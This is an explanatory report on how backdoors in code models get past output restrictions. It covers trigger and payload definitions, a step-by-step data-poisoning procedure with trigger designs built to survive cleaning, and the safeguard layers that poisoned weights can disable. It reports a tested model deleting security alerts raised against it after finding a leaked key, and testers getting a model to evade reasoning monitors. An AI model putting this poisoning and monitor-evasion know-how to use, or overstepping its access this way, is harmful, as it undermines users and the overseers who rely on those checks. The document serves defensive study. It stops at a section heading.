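# Output restrictions on code models, and how backdoors break them or leak secrets

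## What a code model, an output restriction and a backdoor are

A code model is a language model trained or tuned to write, complete or edit software. A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Companies that offer code models place output restrictions on them, which forbid outputs such as working malware or other people's passwords. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests and still produce forbidden output when the trigger is present.

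Below, "developer" means the organisation that builds or deploys the model, and "programmer" means the person who writes software with it.

### How programmers use code models and how developers train them

The oldest form of code model is the completion model. As the programmer types, the editor sends the surrounding code to the model, which proposes the next few lines. Chat models came later. In *Double Backdoored*, Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) explain that a completion model continues the code it is given, while a chat model answers a plain-language request, such as one for a function that calculates a factorial.

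The newest form of code model is the coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits software over many steps. *Addendum to OpenAI o3 and o4-mini system card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's agent Codex, at release, as working in a cloud container, an isolated computing environment that held the user's code and had no internet access. Codex ran the project's tests repeatedly until they passed.

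A program called a harness makes this possible. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, describes the process as a loop. At step k, the harness gives the model f a context cₖ, which contains the instructions, a description of the available tools and the history so far. The model returns an action aₖ = f(cₖ), which is either a closing message or a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with stated arguments. The harness runs the call, then appends aₖ and the result oₖ to cₖ to form the next context, cₖ₊₁.

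The harness often runs with the programmer's own privileges, so a bad output can delete a file or open a connection before anyone has read it. Most of the context also comes from files and command results, which the programmer may never have looked at.

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns by predicting the next token across a vast body of text and code, much of it scraped from public sources. Fine-tuning adapts the model using a smaller, more specific dataset, which for chat models usually includes pairs of instructions and good responses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, describes another common step, reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that score well. Safety training uses these methods to teach the model to decline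 certain requests. An attacker can poison any stage by planting training examples or altering the model's weights (the numbers that training sets).

### What an output restriction is

Let x be the model's entire input, f(x) the model's output, and F(x) the set of outputs the developer forbids for that input. The restriction holds if f(x) is outside F(x) for every x.

Models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so one input can give many different outputs. The word "never" in the strict rule means that none of these outputs may fall in F(x). Developers can't check this for all inputs, but they can measure how often the rule fails on a chosen set of test prompts.

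The forbidden set depends on x because the same code can be proper in one setting and harmful in another. For example, a network scanner is a program that tries to connect to many machines and records which ones answer. An administrator might request one to list the computers on her company's network before an audit, while an intruder might request one to look for a way into a network he has no right to access. The two programs may be identical. A list of banned strings cannot separate these cases, because they differ in purpose, in who owns the network and in who is asking.

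Some of those facts may be in x, for instance in the request itself or in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a deploying company puts before the conversation), but others may not be. If the intruder copies the administrator's wording exactly and nothing else distinguishes them, x is the same for both, and so is F(x). The developer must then serve both, refuse both, or bring in more information, such as a verified account.

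Developers of code models have to restrict malicious uses of techniques that also have legitimate uses. OpenAI's system card (a published safety report) for GPT-5.2-Codex lists reconnaissance, exploit adaptation and malware tooling among the techniques that defenders need for checking patches, responding to incidents and training staff. For codex-1, the model behind the first Codex agent, OpenAI wrote a policy and training data for refusing malware development. It cautioned that protective measures should not get in the way of legitimate work that uses similar techniques, such as programming an operating system's core, the kernel.

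Even with F(x) settled, checking an output against it can be easy or impossible, depending on the kind of rule. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) separates rules about form from rules about behaviour, and shows that a simple program can enforce a ban on certain phrasings exactly by reading the output once from start to finish. A ban on text in the format of a particular access key is also a rule about form. For rules about what a program does when it runs, *LLM Censorship* (2023) applies Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. Under this theorem, no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to a ban on programs that behave as malware.

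The theorem rules out only a general filter for behaviour that never lets a bad program through and never stops a good one. A filter can still catch a great deal of malware, and a very cautious one can block every program it cannot show to be safe. Restricted rules about behaviour can also be decidable. Developers therefore combine imperfect methods, chiefly refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests, and output filters, which check its answers before they reach the user.

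### What a backdoor is

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, define a backdoor as a pair of operations. One turns an ordinary input into a triggered input; the other turns the proper output into the attacker's output. Write τ for the first and π for the second, f for the clean model, g for the backdoored one, and y for the proper answer to x. A successful backdoor then meets two conditions:

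- g(x) ≈ f(x) when the trigger is absent;
- g(τ(x)) = π(y) when the trigger is present.

The attacker's output π(y) is the payload. It can be static, the same text every time, or dynamic, a modified version of the proper answer. Dynamic payloads are more worrying for code because the programmer gets a function that works and has little reason to look closely. Hossen and colleagues designed their attack so that the poisoned answer still performs the requested task but also contains the harmful part.

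A trigger can be a secret password, but *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2024) points out that it can also be something already in the input. One example in the review is a company's name in the header of a source file. The attacker then need not be present, because the victim's own files set off the backdoor. Hossen and colleagues use a whole category of request as the trigger, with no special wording. They call this a separate kind of poisoning attack, but it is also a backdoor under the broader definition used here, because a feature of the input switches the behaviour on.

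Two rates measure how a backdoor performs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears or takes effect. The false-trigger rate is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the payload appears. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without, and the payload appears in the responses to 90 of the first group and 1 of the second. The attack success rate is 90%, and the false-trigger rate is 1%.

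A false-trigger rate of 1% is poor for an attacker. If programmers send this model 100,000 prompts and 100 of them contain the trigger, those 100 produce about 90 payloads and the other 99,900 produce about 999. More than nine in ten payloads would then reach people the attacker did not mean to target, and any of them might report the odd code. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, therefore judge an attack by whether it combines a high success rate, a low false-trigger rate, and little loss of quality on clean inputs.

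*A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) found that papers define "success rate" inconsistently, so published rates need careful comparison. Some papers count any wrong answer to an altered input as a success, while others count only the attacker's chosen answer. If 100 triggered prompts produce 60 payloads and 25 unrelated errors, the success rate is 85% by the first definition and 60% by the second. For agents, Syros and colleagues count a success only when the model emits the payload call and the harness accepts it.

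Ordinary testing misses a good backdoor because test prompts do not contain the trigger, so the model scores as a clean one would. A tester also cannot expect to guess the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, considers a four-token trigger in a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. A tester has a better chance of finding the backdoor if it fires without the trigger, but only if this happens often enough. With a false-trigger rate of 1%, a run of 300 clean prompts has about a 95% chance of producing at least one payload. With a rate of one in 100,000, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The tester must also recognise the payload when it appears.

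### Telling a backdoor from its neighbours

Several other problems can produce the same bad code. Suppose a programmer at a clinic asks a code model for a function that saves files sent in by patients. A safe function checks each file's name and type before storing it, but the one she receives does not.

An ordinary insecure suggestion is one that a code model makes without any attack. Public code is full of common mistakes such as missing checks, and a model that learned from it can repeat them. This happens often. Hossen and colleagues cite an early benchmark, CyberSecEval, in which 30% of test cases resulted in insecure code.

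With different training, the model could produce the same function, character for character, because of a backdoor. In this case, an attacker has planted training examples that make the model omit the check whenever the clinic's name is in the file header and keep it for everyone else. The programmer can't tell which case she is in by reading the function, but she could by comparing many outputs generated with and without the clinic's name.

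An attacker can make even the clean model leave out file checks by adding an instruction to a document in the project folder, which the model reads as part of its work and follows. This is indirect prompt injection, a form of prompt injection in which the hostile text comes from material the model reads rather than from the user. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

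Prompt injection is the easiest of these to confuse with a backdoor, because a backdoor's trigger can reach the model by the same route as an injected instruction. In the attack that Syros and colleagues built, the trigger arrives inside the result of a tool call. One way to tell them apart is to replace the model. Another model can also read and follow an injected instruction, but a trigger usually has no such effect on a model that nobody has poisoned.

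A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an honestly trained model to break its rules, with no tampering with the model or its files. For example, a user whose request for malware is refused might disguise it as role-play or put it in an unusual encoding until the model complies. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex with known jailbreaks across several kinds of harm and scored 0.933 of the answers as not unsafe, against 0.967 for the previous model. That is roughly one failure in 15 with no backdoor involved, although OpenAI considered the result acceptable for a model it did not expect people to use for conversation. A jailbreak exploits a gap that training left by accident, which the developer can search for with the same prompts an outsider would try, whereas a backdoor is created on purpose by someone who already knows how to trigger it.

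In the last variation, the function does check the files, but it also gives full access to anyone who supplies a password that only the attacker knows. This is a software backdoor, a secret entrance in the program itself. Removing the model from the clinic's computers would not close it. Deleting the function would, but a backdoored model could then write the same entrance into the next project. A model backdoor and a software backdoor can each exist alone. The title of *Double Backdoored* refers to both together, when a backdoored model writes software with a backdoor in it.

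### Three ways a triggered model breaks a rule

A backdoor breaks an output restriction when the payload belongs to the forbidden set, that is, when π(y) is in F(τ(x)). Not every backdoor does this, and the one in Khilar's worked example makes a model agree with a user who names the wrong capital city, which is a fault but not really a forbidden output. The cases relevant to this report fall into three groups, which differ in who knows about the trigger and who is harmed by the backdoor.

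In the first case, a programmer asks for something legitimate and receives forbidden code. She does not know that a trigger exists and may ship the code to her own customers. Vassilev and colleagues call this an integrity violation, meaning that the attacker makes the system work against its intended purpose. With an agent, the forbidden output may be a command that the harness runs immediately. Such a command can also harm availability, for example by wiping the project's files.

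In the second case, the user knows the trigger and uses it to stop the model from refusing requests. The payload is compliance with whatever he asks for, rather than a fixed piece of code. The victims are the people he uses the output against. Vassilev and colleagues call this goal misuse enablement, and note that a planted word or phrase can serve as a universal jailbreak.

The third is the disclosure of private data, which the same taxonomy classes as a privacy compromise. The data may come from the model's training set, parts of which it can memorise, or from files and conversations the model can access while it works. The disclosure harms the owner of the secret, who may never have used the model. This failure can also occur when no attacker has interfered with training, because a clean model may reproduce a memorised password for someone who prompts it well.

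## How developers restrict what a code model may write

Developers apply several restrictions before a model's code reaches the programmer. They give the model standing instructions, check incoming prompts, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its output, and limit what an agent can access while it works. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so an attacker who alters the weights can undo it. Most of the other restrictions are programs or settings outside the model, so they stay in place even if the weights change.

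### Instructions and checks before the model answers

The system prompt is the easiest restriction to change, because a company can rewrite it without retraining the model. GitHub uses one in Copilot, its coding assistant, to tell the model to follow content policies and refuse requests that may break them, according to its *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions. GitHub also confines the model to predicting the next edit within a defined window, and requires it to answer in code edits rather than free text.

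Instructions like these work only if the model obeys them. OpenAI trains its coding agents to prioritize some sources of instructions over others, so that a malicious instruction in a project file does not override the user's request. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), codex-1 ignored injected instructions in 98% of tests. Some of these instructions told the model to end its task early, and others told it to take a particular action in a later step. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) gives the same figure for the next model, GPT-5-Codex. Because this obedience comes from training, an attacker who controls the weights can remove it, either entirely or only when a trigger is present.

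A prompt check is a separate program that reads the request before the model does. In *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, Salva describes a proxy server that sits between the programmer's editor and the model. The proxy tests each prompt for toxic language, for relevance to software, and for attempts to trick the model into revealing how it works. The model receives only the prompts that pass.

OpenAI introduced two prompt monitors with codex-1. One is a classifier that looks for attempts to generate malware. The other flags tasks that break the company's wider policies, such as a request for a website that sells illegal drugs. OpenAI describes both as part of its abuse detection programme and does not say that a flag stops the request.

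How much a prompt check helps against a backdoor depends on who knows the trigger. Someone who uses a trigger to switch off refusals must still tell the model what he wants, so a monitor can recognise a request for malware regardless of how the model would have answered. But the programmer at the clinic doesn't know the trigger and asks for an ordinary upload function. Her poisoned model leaves out a file check, and a monitor would find nothing wrong with her request.

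### Refusal training and the Codex malware policy

OpenAI already had policies and training data that taught ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, such as how to make illegal drugs, and these carried over to related coding tasks. For codex-1, the company added a more detailed malware policy and built a pipeline that generated synthetic prompts, code snippets and environment configurations for training, covering situations where malware might come up. The pipeline presumably included environments because an agent sees a whole project as well as a request.

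OpenAI used this material to teach the model to refuse some high-risk requests, to give only background or defensive content in other cases, and to help with dual-use work without refusing or hedging too much. Under such a policy, a model might explain how pasted malware spreads so that an administrator can remove it, but decline to make it spread faster. The company added edge cases and adversarial examples to test how the model chose among these responses.

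In later evaluations, codex-1 refused 97% of requests in a large synthetic benchmark of malware-related tasks, which included ambiguous and dual-use prompts. It refused 98% in a "golden set" of cases that OpenAI's policy experts put together.

A model that refused everything would score a perfect 1 on these tests, and OpenAI did not publish how often codex-1 wrongly refused harmless coding requests. A backdoored model could also earn the same scores, as it could on any ordinary test.

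GPT-5-Codex scored 1 on the golden set in September 2025. OpenAI reused the training approach for its next agent model, and the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) again reports a score of 1. By then the test could no longer show whether a new model was better than the last.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) replaced that measure with a broader one, which tracks how often the model complies with a policy covering malware creation, credential theft and chained exploitation, in which an attacker combines several security flaws. OpenAI reported that the training reduced helpfulness minimally on harmless cybersecurity requests and slightly on high-risk dual-use ones.

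In February 2026 the policy became more finely graded. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for classing dangerous abilities. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model reached that level and acted as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sorts requests into three levels:

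- **Low-risk dual use** covers legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly help an attacker. The model complies in full.
- **High-risk dual use** covers complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and similar work that stops short of causing damage. The model gives the most helpful answer it can while leaving out the high-risk information.
- **Harmful actions** include working malware, credential theft and destructive acts against other people's systems. The model refuses or steers the conversation away.

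OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on real user traffic and synthetic prompts, in both chat and agent settings. The model complied with the policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex. It did slightly worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.2-Thinking, but was more helpful with legitimate requests.

The largest reported gain came with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. On cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). These prompts were attempts to defeat the refusals, so the result does not indicate a decline from the perfect golden-set scores of 2025.

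OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's systems flag these users, but the model does the refusing, so altered weights could defeat this measure even if the systems classified every account correctly.

### Filters on the finished code

An output filter inspects what the model has written. In Copilot, the response returns through the proxy server, which repeats the tests for toxic language and relevance and then applies further checks.

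According to Salva, the proxy looks for obvious bugs and common vulnerabilities, among other things. One such vulnerability is SQL injection, where a program pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command, letting the visitor add their own commands. Another is cross-site scripting, where a web page treats a visitor's text as code and runs it in other people's browsers.

The proxy also cuts off responses that contain unique identifiers, including email addresses, IP addresses and hard-coded credentials (passwords or keys written directly into a program). It does this whether the model invented the password, copied it from an open file or memorised it in training.

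Copilot administrators can also turn on a filter that blocks suggestions of more than about 150 characters that match public code on GitHub. The filter removes spaces and tabs from a suggestion before comparing it with an index of that code. GitHub estimates that about 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code, mostly when the programmer has just begun a file or project and the model has little context.

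The filter is meant to prevent copying, but it could also stop some backdoors. If an attacker plants poisoned code in a public repository and the model reproduces a long stretch of it exactly, the filter would discard the suggestion. A payload of a line or two would be too short to trigger the filter.

GitHub's current documentation partly confirms this description. In the card for inline suggestions, GitHub states that its filters block harmful or offensive content and insecure code, and that it either blocks public-code matches or shows them with their source and licence, depending on the user's settings. Its account of these safeguards mentions neither a 150-character threshold nor the removal of credentials. Salva's guide is undated, so those two details may no longer hold. GitHub also lists code vulnerability among the risks it evaluates, but gives no score with that list, so it is unknown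 how much insecure code the filter catches.

Scanners for insecure code generally compare a program with known bad patterns. This works well for SQL injection, where the dangerous line appears in the code, but missing checks are harder to detect. A scanner that reads only the clinic's upload function can't determine whether the programmer forgot to check the file type or does so in another file. Flagging every such function would interrupt a lot of sound work, but flagging none would let the poisoned version through.

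OpenAI's main filter for GPT-5.3-Codex uses two tiers to detect dangerous assistance. A fast classifier first checks whether a prompt or response concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second language model, the safety reasoner, assigns the content to a level of OpenAI's policy and determines whether the user may see it.

OpenAI published the recall of both tiers and the precision of the second. Recall is the share of its target content that a filter catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI set the first classifier to a recall of at least 90%. It tested the safety reasoner on a deliberately difficult set of borderline cases and jailbreaks that had worked on an earlier version.

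On that set, the reasoner had a recall of 77.8% for user prompts and 88.8% for the model's responses. Precision was much lower, at 37.1% and 24.1%. For every 100 responses that should have been blocked, the reasoner caught about 89 and wrongly flagged about 280 others. OpenAI chose this balance, accepting that the filter would sometimes stop low-risk work.

The test set was much harder than everyday traffic, so these figures don't measure the share of all harmless requests that the filter blocks. But they show why a developer can't keep tightening a filter until nothing harmful gets through. OpenAI lists false alarms as a security problem, because reviewers who have to read many of them take longer to find the real attackers. It also warned that safety checks on Astra could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

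The two tiers also miss more together than either does alone. If the first forwards 90% of the relevant responses to the second, and the second catches 88.8% of those, the pair catches about 80%. This is a rough estimate, because OpenAI measured the tiers on different sets. The first tier might miss a poisoned upload function, because an ordinary web function with a missing line may not look like cybersecurity content.

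OpenAI paid red teamers, testers who play the part of attackers, to look for ways around the safety reasoner. They spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on all six sample requests, and found six complete ones, or one about every 229 hours. In a separate campaign of 2,151 hours, other testers looked for content that the reasoner should have blocked and found 132 confirmed misses.

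The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was much faster, developing a universal jailbreak that used a single message in about ten hours. It succeeded on 77.8% of requests when given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI's monitors would have many chances to notice someone making 200 attempts through a real account. The company uses flagged sessions to decide whether to warn a user, restrict the account or ban it.

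Account penalties work better against deliberate misuse than against a backdoor aimed at programmers. If a poisoned model wrote malware in response to a user's innocent request, that user's account would be flagged.

OpenAI sometimes reroutes flagged requests instead of blocking them. According to its *Cyber Safety* guidance for Codex, classifiers send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills. This could also protect against backdoors, because a trigger planted only in the first model should do nothing in the second. The protection would be weaker if both models had learned from the same poisoned data.

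### Limits on what an agent can reach

A coding agent takes actions as well as writing code, so developers also restrict what it can access. They usually do this with a sandbox, such as the isolated container in which codex-1 worked. This container had network access while it copied the project and installed packages, but lost it before the model took control. The model therefore could not attack a website or send the user's code to anyone outside. It could access the project's files but nothing else on the user's computer.

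Users wanted more freedom than this. With the network closed, an agent that needs a missing package halfway through a task can't download it. By September 2025, OpenAI let users choose for each project which websites, if any, the agent could visit. It also offered a version of Codex that ran on the user's own machine, where the operating system enforces the sandbox. By default, the agent still had no network access and could edit only files in the current project, but users could approve a command to run outside these limits. OpenAI warned that opening the network brings risks such as prompt injection and leaked credentials.

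A sandbox with a closed network blocks a forbidden connection whether the agent attempted it because of a mistake, an injected instruction or a trigger. This makes the sandbox one of the stronger protections against a backdoored agent, but only for actions that cross its boundary. It does not stop the agent from deleting files inside the project or writing insecure code. In the clinic example, the agent writes the faulty function into a file it is allowed to edit, and the programmer later copies it to a server outside the sandbox.

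The May 2025 card lists no automated scanner among its protections against insecure code. OpenAI relied on the sandbox to contain accidents during the task and on the programmer to review the result. Codex shows the programmer a log of the commands it ran and a diff, which displays every line it added or removed. She can use these to catch a payload if she recognises it.

Isolation can also have unintended gaps. When OpenAI tested the attack skills of GPT-5.3-Codex in a simulated network, the model found a key left in a log. It used the key to enter the system that collected security alerts, deleted the alerts against it, and completed the task. OpenAI closed this route, and the model then tried similar methods without success. This happened in a test range, not the Codex sandbox, but it shows that a capable agent can find and use a credential that its operators forgot.

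OpenAI added monitoring for Astra that covers what an agent does within its limits and applies whenever the public version uses tools. Classifiers check the model's written reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before work continues.

The monitors are vulnerable to backdoors because they read reasoning that the model itself writes. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has not seen Astra do this to a comparable extent without being instructed to, and Astra behaved better overall in OpenAI's other tests. Still, an attacker who can train a model to take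 a forbidden action might also train it to write innocent-looking reasoning beforehand.

### The same model under different safeguards

Many rules about code depend on who is asking, which cannot be determined from the code. In 2026, developers increasingly responded by giving vetted users fuller access. OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Logged-in users had the advanced capabilities by default, under monitoring, but those who frequently used the high-risk ones had to verify their identity. The programme supports work such as malware analysis and penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to try to break into its systems. Members who frequently sought help with harmful actions could lose their access.

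By August 2026 OpenAI's access scheme was called Daybreak and had two tiers, Blue and Red. TechRadar reported in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* that the company had also released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for authorised vulnerability research, only to approved users.

Astra followed in September with different limits for different users. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the general version as restricted to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws, and blocked from writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced security work first and extend it through Daybreak Blue later. The company published a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws, and noted that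 the score came from the model with Blue access, not the default configuration.

OpenAI moved further toward separate models in November 2026, when it introduced GPT-6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. At first, only selected customers in the Red tier could use it, while all Red customers gained access to the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum, reports that Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and Google, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, also keep their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers.

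Tiered access makes the forbidden set F(x) depend on the account as well as the prompt. What a backdoor could unlock then depends on whether the tiers share weights. If one set of weights serves both the public and vetted users, the public model can write exploits, and only refusals and filters prevent it from doing so. A trigger that removed the refusals would leave only the filters. If the developer trains a separate model for vetted users, such as GPT-6 Cyber, it can keep the additional training out of the public version.

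### Rules inside and outside the weights

Let f now stand for the deployed model, with or without a backdoor, and let g be a filter placed after it. The filter receives the input x and the output f(x), and either passes the output on unchanged or replaces it with a harmless message. The whole system returns

s(x) = g(x, f(x)).

A forbidden output reaches the programmer only if f(x) is in F(x) and g passes it. A backdoor lets the attacker make f(x) fall in F(x) whenever the trigger is present, but it gives him no direct control over what g passes, because g is a separate program.

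OpenAI's safety reasoner caught 88.8% of forbidden responses on its test set. If a filter caught a backdoor's payload at the same rate, and the backdoor produced that payload on 90% of triggered prompts, the attack would succeed on about 10% of triggered prompts (0.90 × 0.112).

The attacker need not accept that rate, because he chooses the payload. If the payload is the same text every time and the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, the filter will stop either all of the payloads or none, so the success rate will be either 0% or the original 90%. An average catch rate is therefore a poor guide to a particular attacker's success, especially if he can use the same product and learn what its filter allows.

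How far the filter g can be trusted also depends on the rule it enforces. A filter that bans text in the format of an access key keeps working no matter how an attacker has changed the model, but it would miss a key written in another form. With rules about behaviour, an attacker can target the cases that the filter gets wrong.

Some filters are also less separate from the model than they appear. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read a model's internal numerical states while it runs. Changing the model's weights can change those states, so a classifier built for the clean model might misread a poisoned one. A filter that is a language model could also carry a backdoor if its developer trained it on the same poisoned data.

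Finally, a model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer keeps any refusals trained into its weights, but it comes without the filters, account checks and sandboxes that the original developer runs on its servers. The user has to supply these, and until a filter is added, s(x) equals f(x).

| Layer | What it inspects | Can changed weights disable it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing itself; the model reads it with the request | Yes, because the model has to choose to follow it |
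| Prompt check | The request, before the model answers | No, but an innocent request gives it nothing to catch |
| Refusal training | The whole input, inside the model | Yes, for all inputs or only when a trigger is present |
| Output filter or code scanner | The finished text, code or tool call | Not directly, but the attacker can choose a payload that it misses |
| Monitor of reasoning or internal states | The model's written reasoning, or its activations | Partly, because the weights shape what the monitor reads |
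| Account checks and access tiers | Identity, past flags and patterns of use | No, except where the model itself applies the stricter rule |
| Sandbox | Network connections and access to files | No, but it does not judge the code that leaves with the programmer |
| Human review | The changed lines and the log of commands | No, but the reviewer must recognise the payload |

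## How a trigger is trained into a code model

An attacker who poisons the training data does not have to change the model's weights directly, because the developer's training run does that.

### The poisoning procedure

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a set D of clean pairs (x, y), where x is a request and y is a good answer. An attacker who wants the model to leave out file checks, but only for the clinic, could proceed as follows:

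1. He collects a set S of clean examples in which someone asks for an upload function and receives a safe one.
2. He applies the trigger operation τ to each input, which here means adding the clinic's name to the file header. He can skip this step, as Hussain and colleagues point out, for any example that already contains the trigger.
3. He applies the payload operation π to each output, which removes the check.
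4. He gets the altered pairs into the developer's data, and the developer trains on the mixture.

The poisoned set P and the full training set D′ are then

P = {(τ(x), π(y)) : (x, y) ∈ S} and D′ = D ∪ P.

The poison rate ε is the fraction of training examples that are poisoned, |P| / |D′|. If D has 9,900 examples and P has 100, ε is 1%.

The attacker may also add clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, when they trained a model to answer harmful questions only after a trigger. For every harmful question with the trigger, followed by an answer, they included one without the trigger, followed by a refusal. This contrast trains the model to respond to the trigger rather than the topic.

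Pre-training data is running text with no separate requests and answers, so a poisoned document contains the trigger followed by the payload. Researchers usually count ε in tokens for this kind of data.

### Why training picks up the trigger and leaves other behaviour alone

Training works by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights θ in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training examples. On a poisoned mixture, the loss is

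L(θ) = (1 − ε) L_clean(θ) + ε L_poison(θ).

In the clinic example, the clinic's name appears almost only in poisoned examples, so very little clean data counteracts the faulty answer. Thousands of ordinary examples train the model to include the file check when the name is absent. The model can fit both groups by making its answer depend on the name. If the name were also common in clean examples with the check intact, those examples would conflict with the poisoned ones, and the attack would need more poisoned examples.

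Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, describe the trigger as a shortcut that is easier to learn than the real features of the code. They scored candidate triggers by how rare they were in public code and by how fast the loss on triggered examples fell early in training. Both scores helped predict which attacks would succeed.

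*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) helps explain why clean behaviour barely changes. Let θ₀ be the weights that minimise the clean loss, H the matrix describing the curvature of that loss at θ₀, and p the gradient of the poisoned loss there. For a small ε, training on the mixture moves the weights by about −εH⁻¹p. Because θ₀ minimises the clean loss, this small move raises that loss by only about ½ε²q, where q = pᵀH⁻¹p.

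The poisoned loss has no minimum at θ₀, so the same move reduces it by about εq. At a poison rate of 1%, the poisoned loss falls by 0.01q, and the damage to clean performance is 0.00005q, which is 200 times smaller.

This holds only for small changes and smooth losses. In Halder and colleagues' pre-training runs, the damage to clean performance grew as a non-integer power of ε, which the smooth theory cannot produce. They suggest that rare but informative examples cause this. In these runs, they also used random corruption at higher poison rates and did not measure whether a backdoor worked.

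Measurements of backdoored models show little damage to their ordinary performance. Ye and colleagues' attacks often succeeded more than 93% of the time at a 5% poison rate, and the model lost less than 1% of its performance on its main task. Souly and colleagues compared one poisoned model with its clean original on eight standard benchmarks and found no difference larger than one percentage point.

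### Kinds of trigger

The attacker's choice of trigger determines who can set off the backdoor. These illustrations are invented and harmless:

| Kind of trigger | Illustration | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | The words "seven green kettles" in a comment | The attacker types it or plants it in a file |
| Dead code | A line that prints a greeting only if 2 is greater than 3 | It arrives in code that the attacker wrote |
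| Renamed identifier | A variable called "total" becomes "total_kt" | It arrives in code that the attacker wrote |
| Meaning-preserving rewrite | One kind of loop replaced by another that does the same job | The attacker rewrites the code, or a programmer happens to use that style |
| Project or user group | A clinic's name in a licence notice | The victim's own files contain it |
| Region of embedding space | Any request about sorting a list, however worded | The user asks about the topic |

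A trigger can vary between poisoned examples. Hussain and colleagues describe using a small grammar to generate new dead code for each example, so that no single string appears in all of them. They also describe two-part triggers, such as a certain comment together with a certain line of code.

Developers can remove the simpler code triggers before training by using standard analysis tools to find code that can never run, and a program to rename every variable in a dataset consistently. Ye and colleagues designed their triggers to survive this cleaning by rewriting working code in a rare style, such as an unusual form of loop, so that it still works. When they had a language model rewrite the code in a standard style, this disrupted over 97% of the older triggers but only about 63% of theirs. Forcing all code into one style could remove the rest, but they consider that impractical.

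To target a particular group, the attacker looks for a trigger line that is common in the group's files and rare elsewhere. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) suggests licence texts and import statements, which the attacker can read if the group's project is public. If the project is private, the attacker can guess that its files contain the company's name.

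The last row of the table involves embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent tokens or longer texts inside a model. Texts with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The attack by Hossen and colleagues, which used a whole category of request as its trigger, can be understood in terms of embeddings, because requests in the same category tend to have similar ones.

Rubel and colleagues use embeddings to hide the payload. Their poisoned examples never contain the full insecure function call, so a scanner would not find it there. Each example changes one word in the trigger and a matching word in the payload, and the two words are always separated by roughly the same distance and direction in embedding space. A model trained on the pairs "cat, cats" and "lamp, lamps" may complete "door" with "doors", even though "doors" was not in those pairs. The poisoned model likewise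 completes the insecure call when given the victim's real file.

A trigger can be the length of the input. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, an attack by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo in which the payload appears once the input passes a certain length. The attack needed as few as 90 poisoned examples, and the triggered inputs contained no unusual text.

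### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

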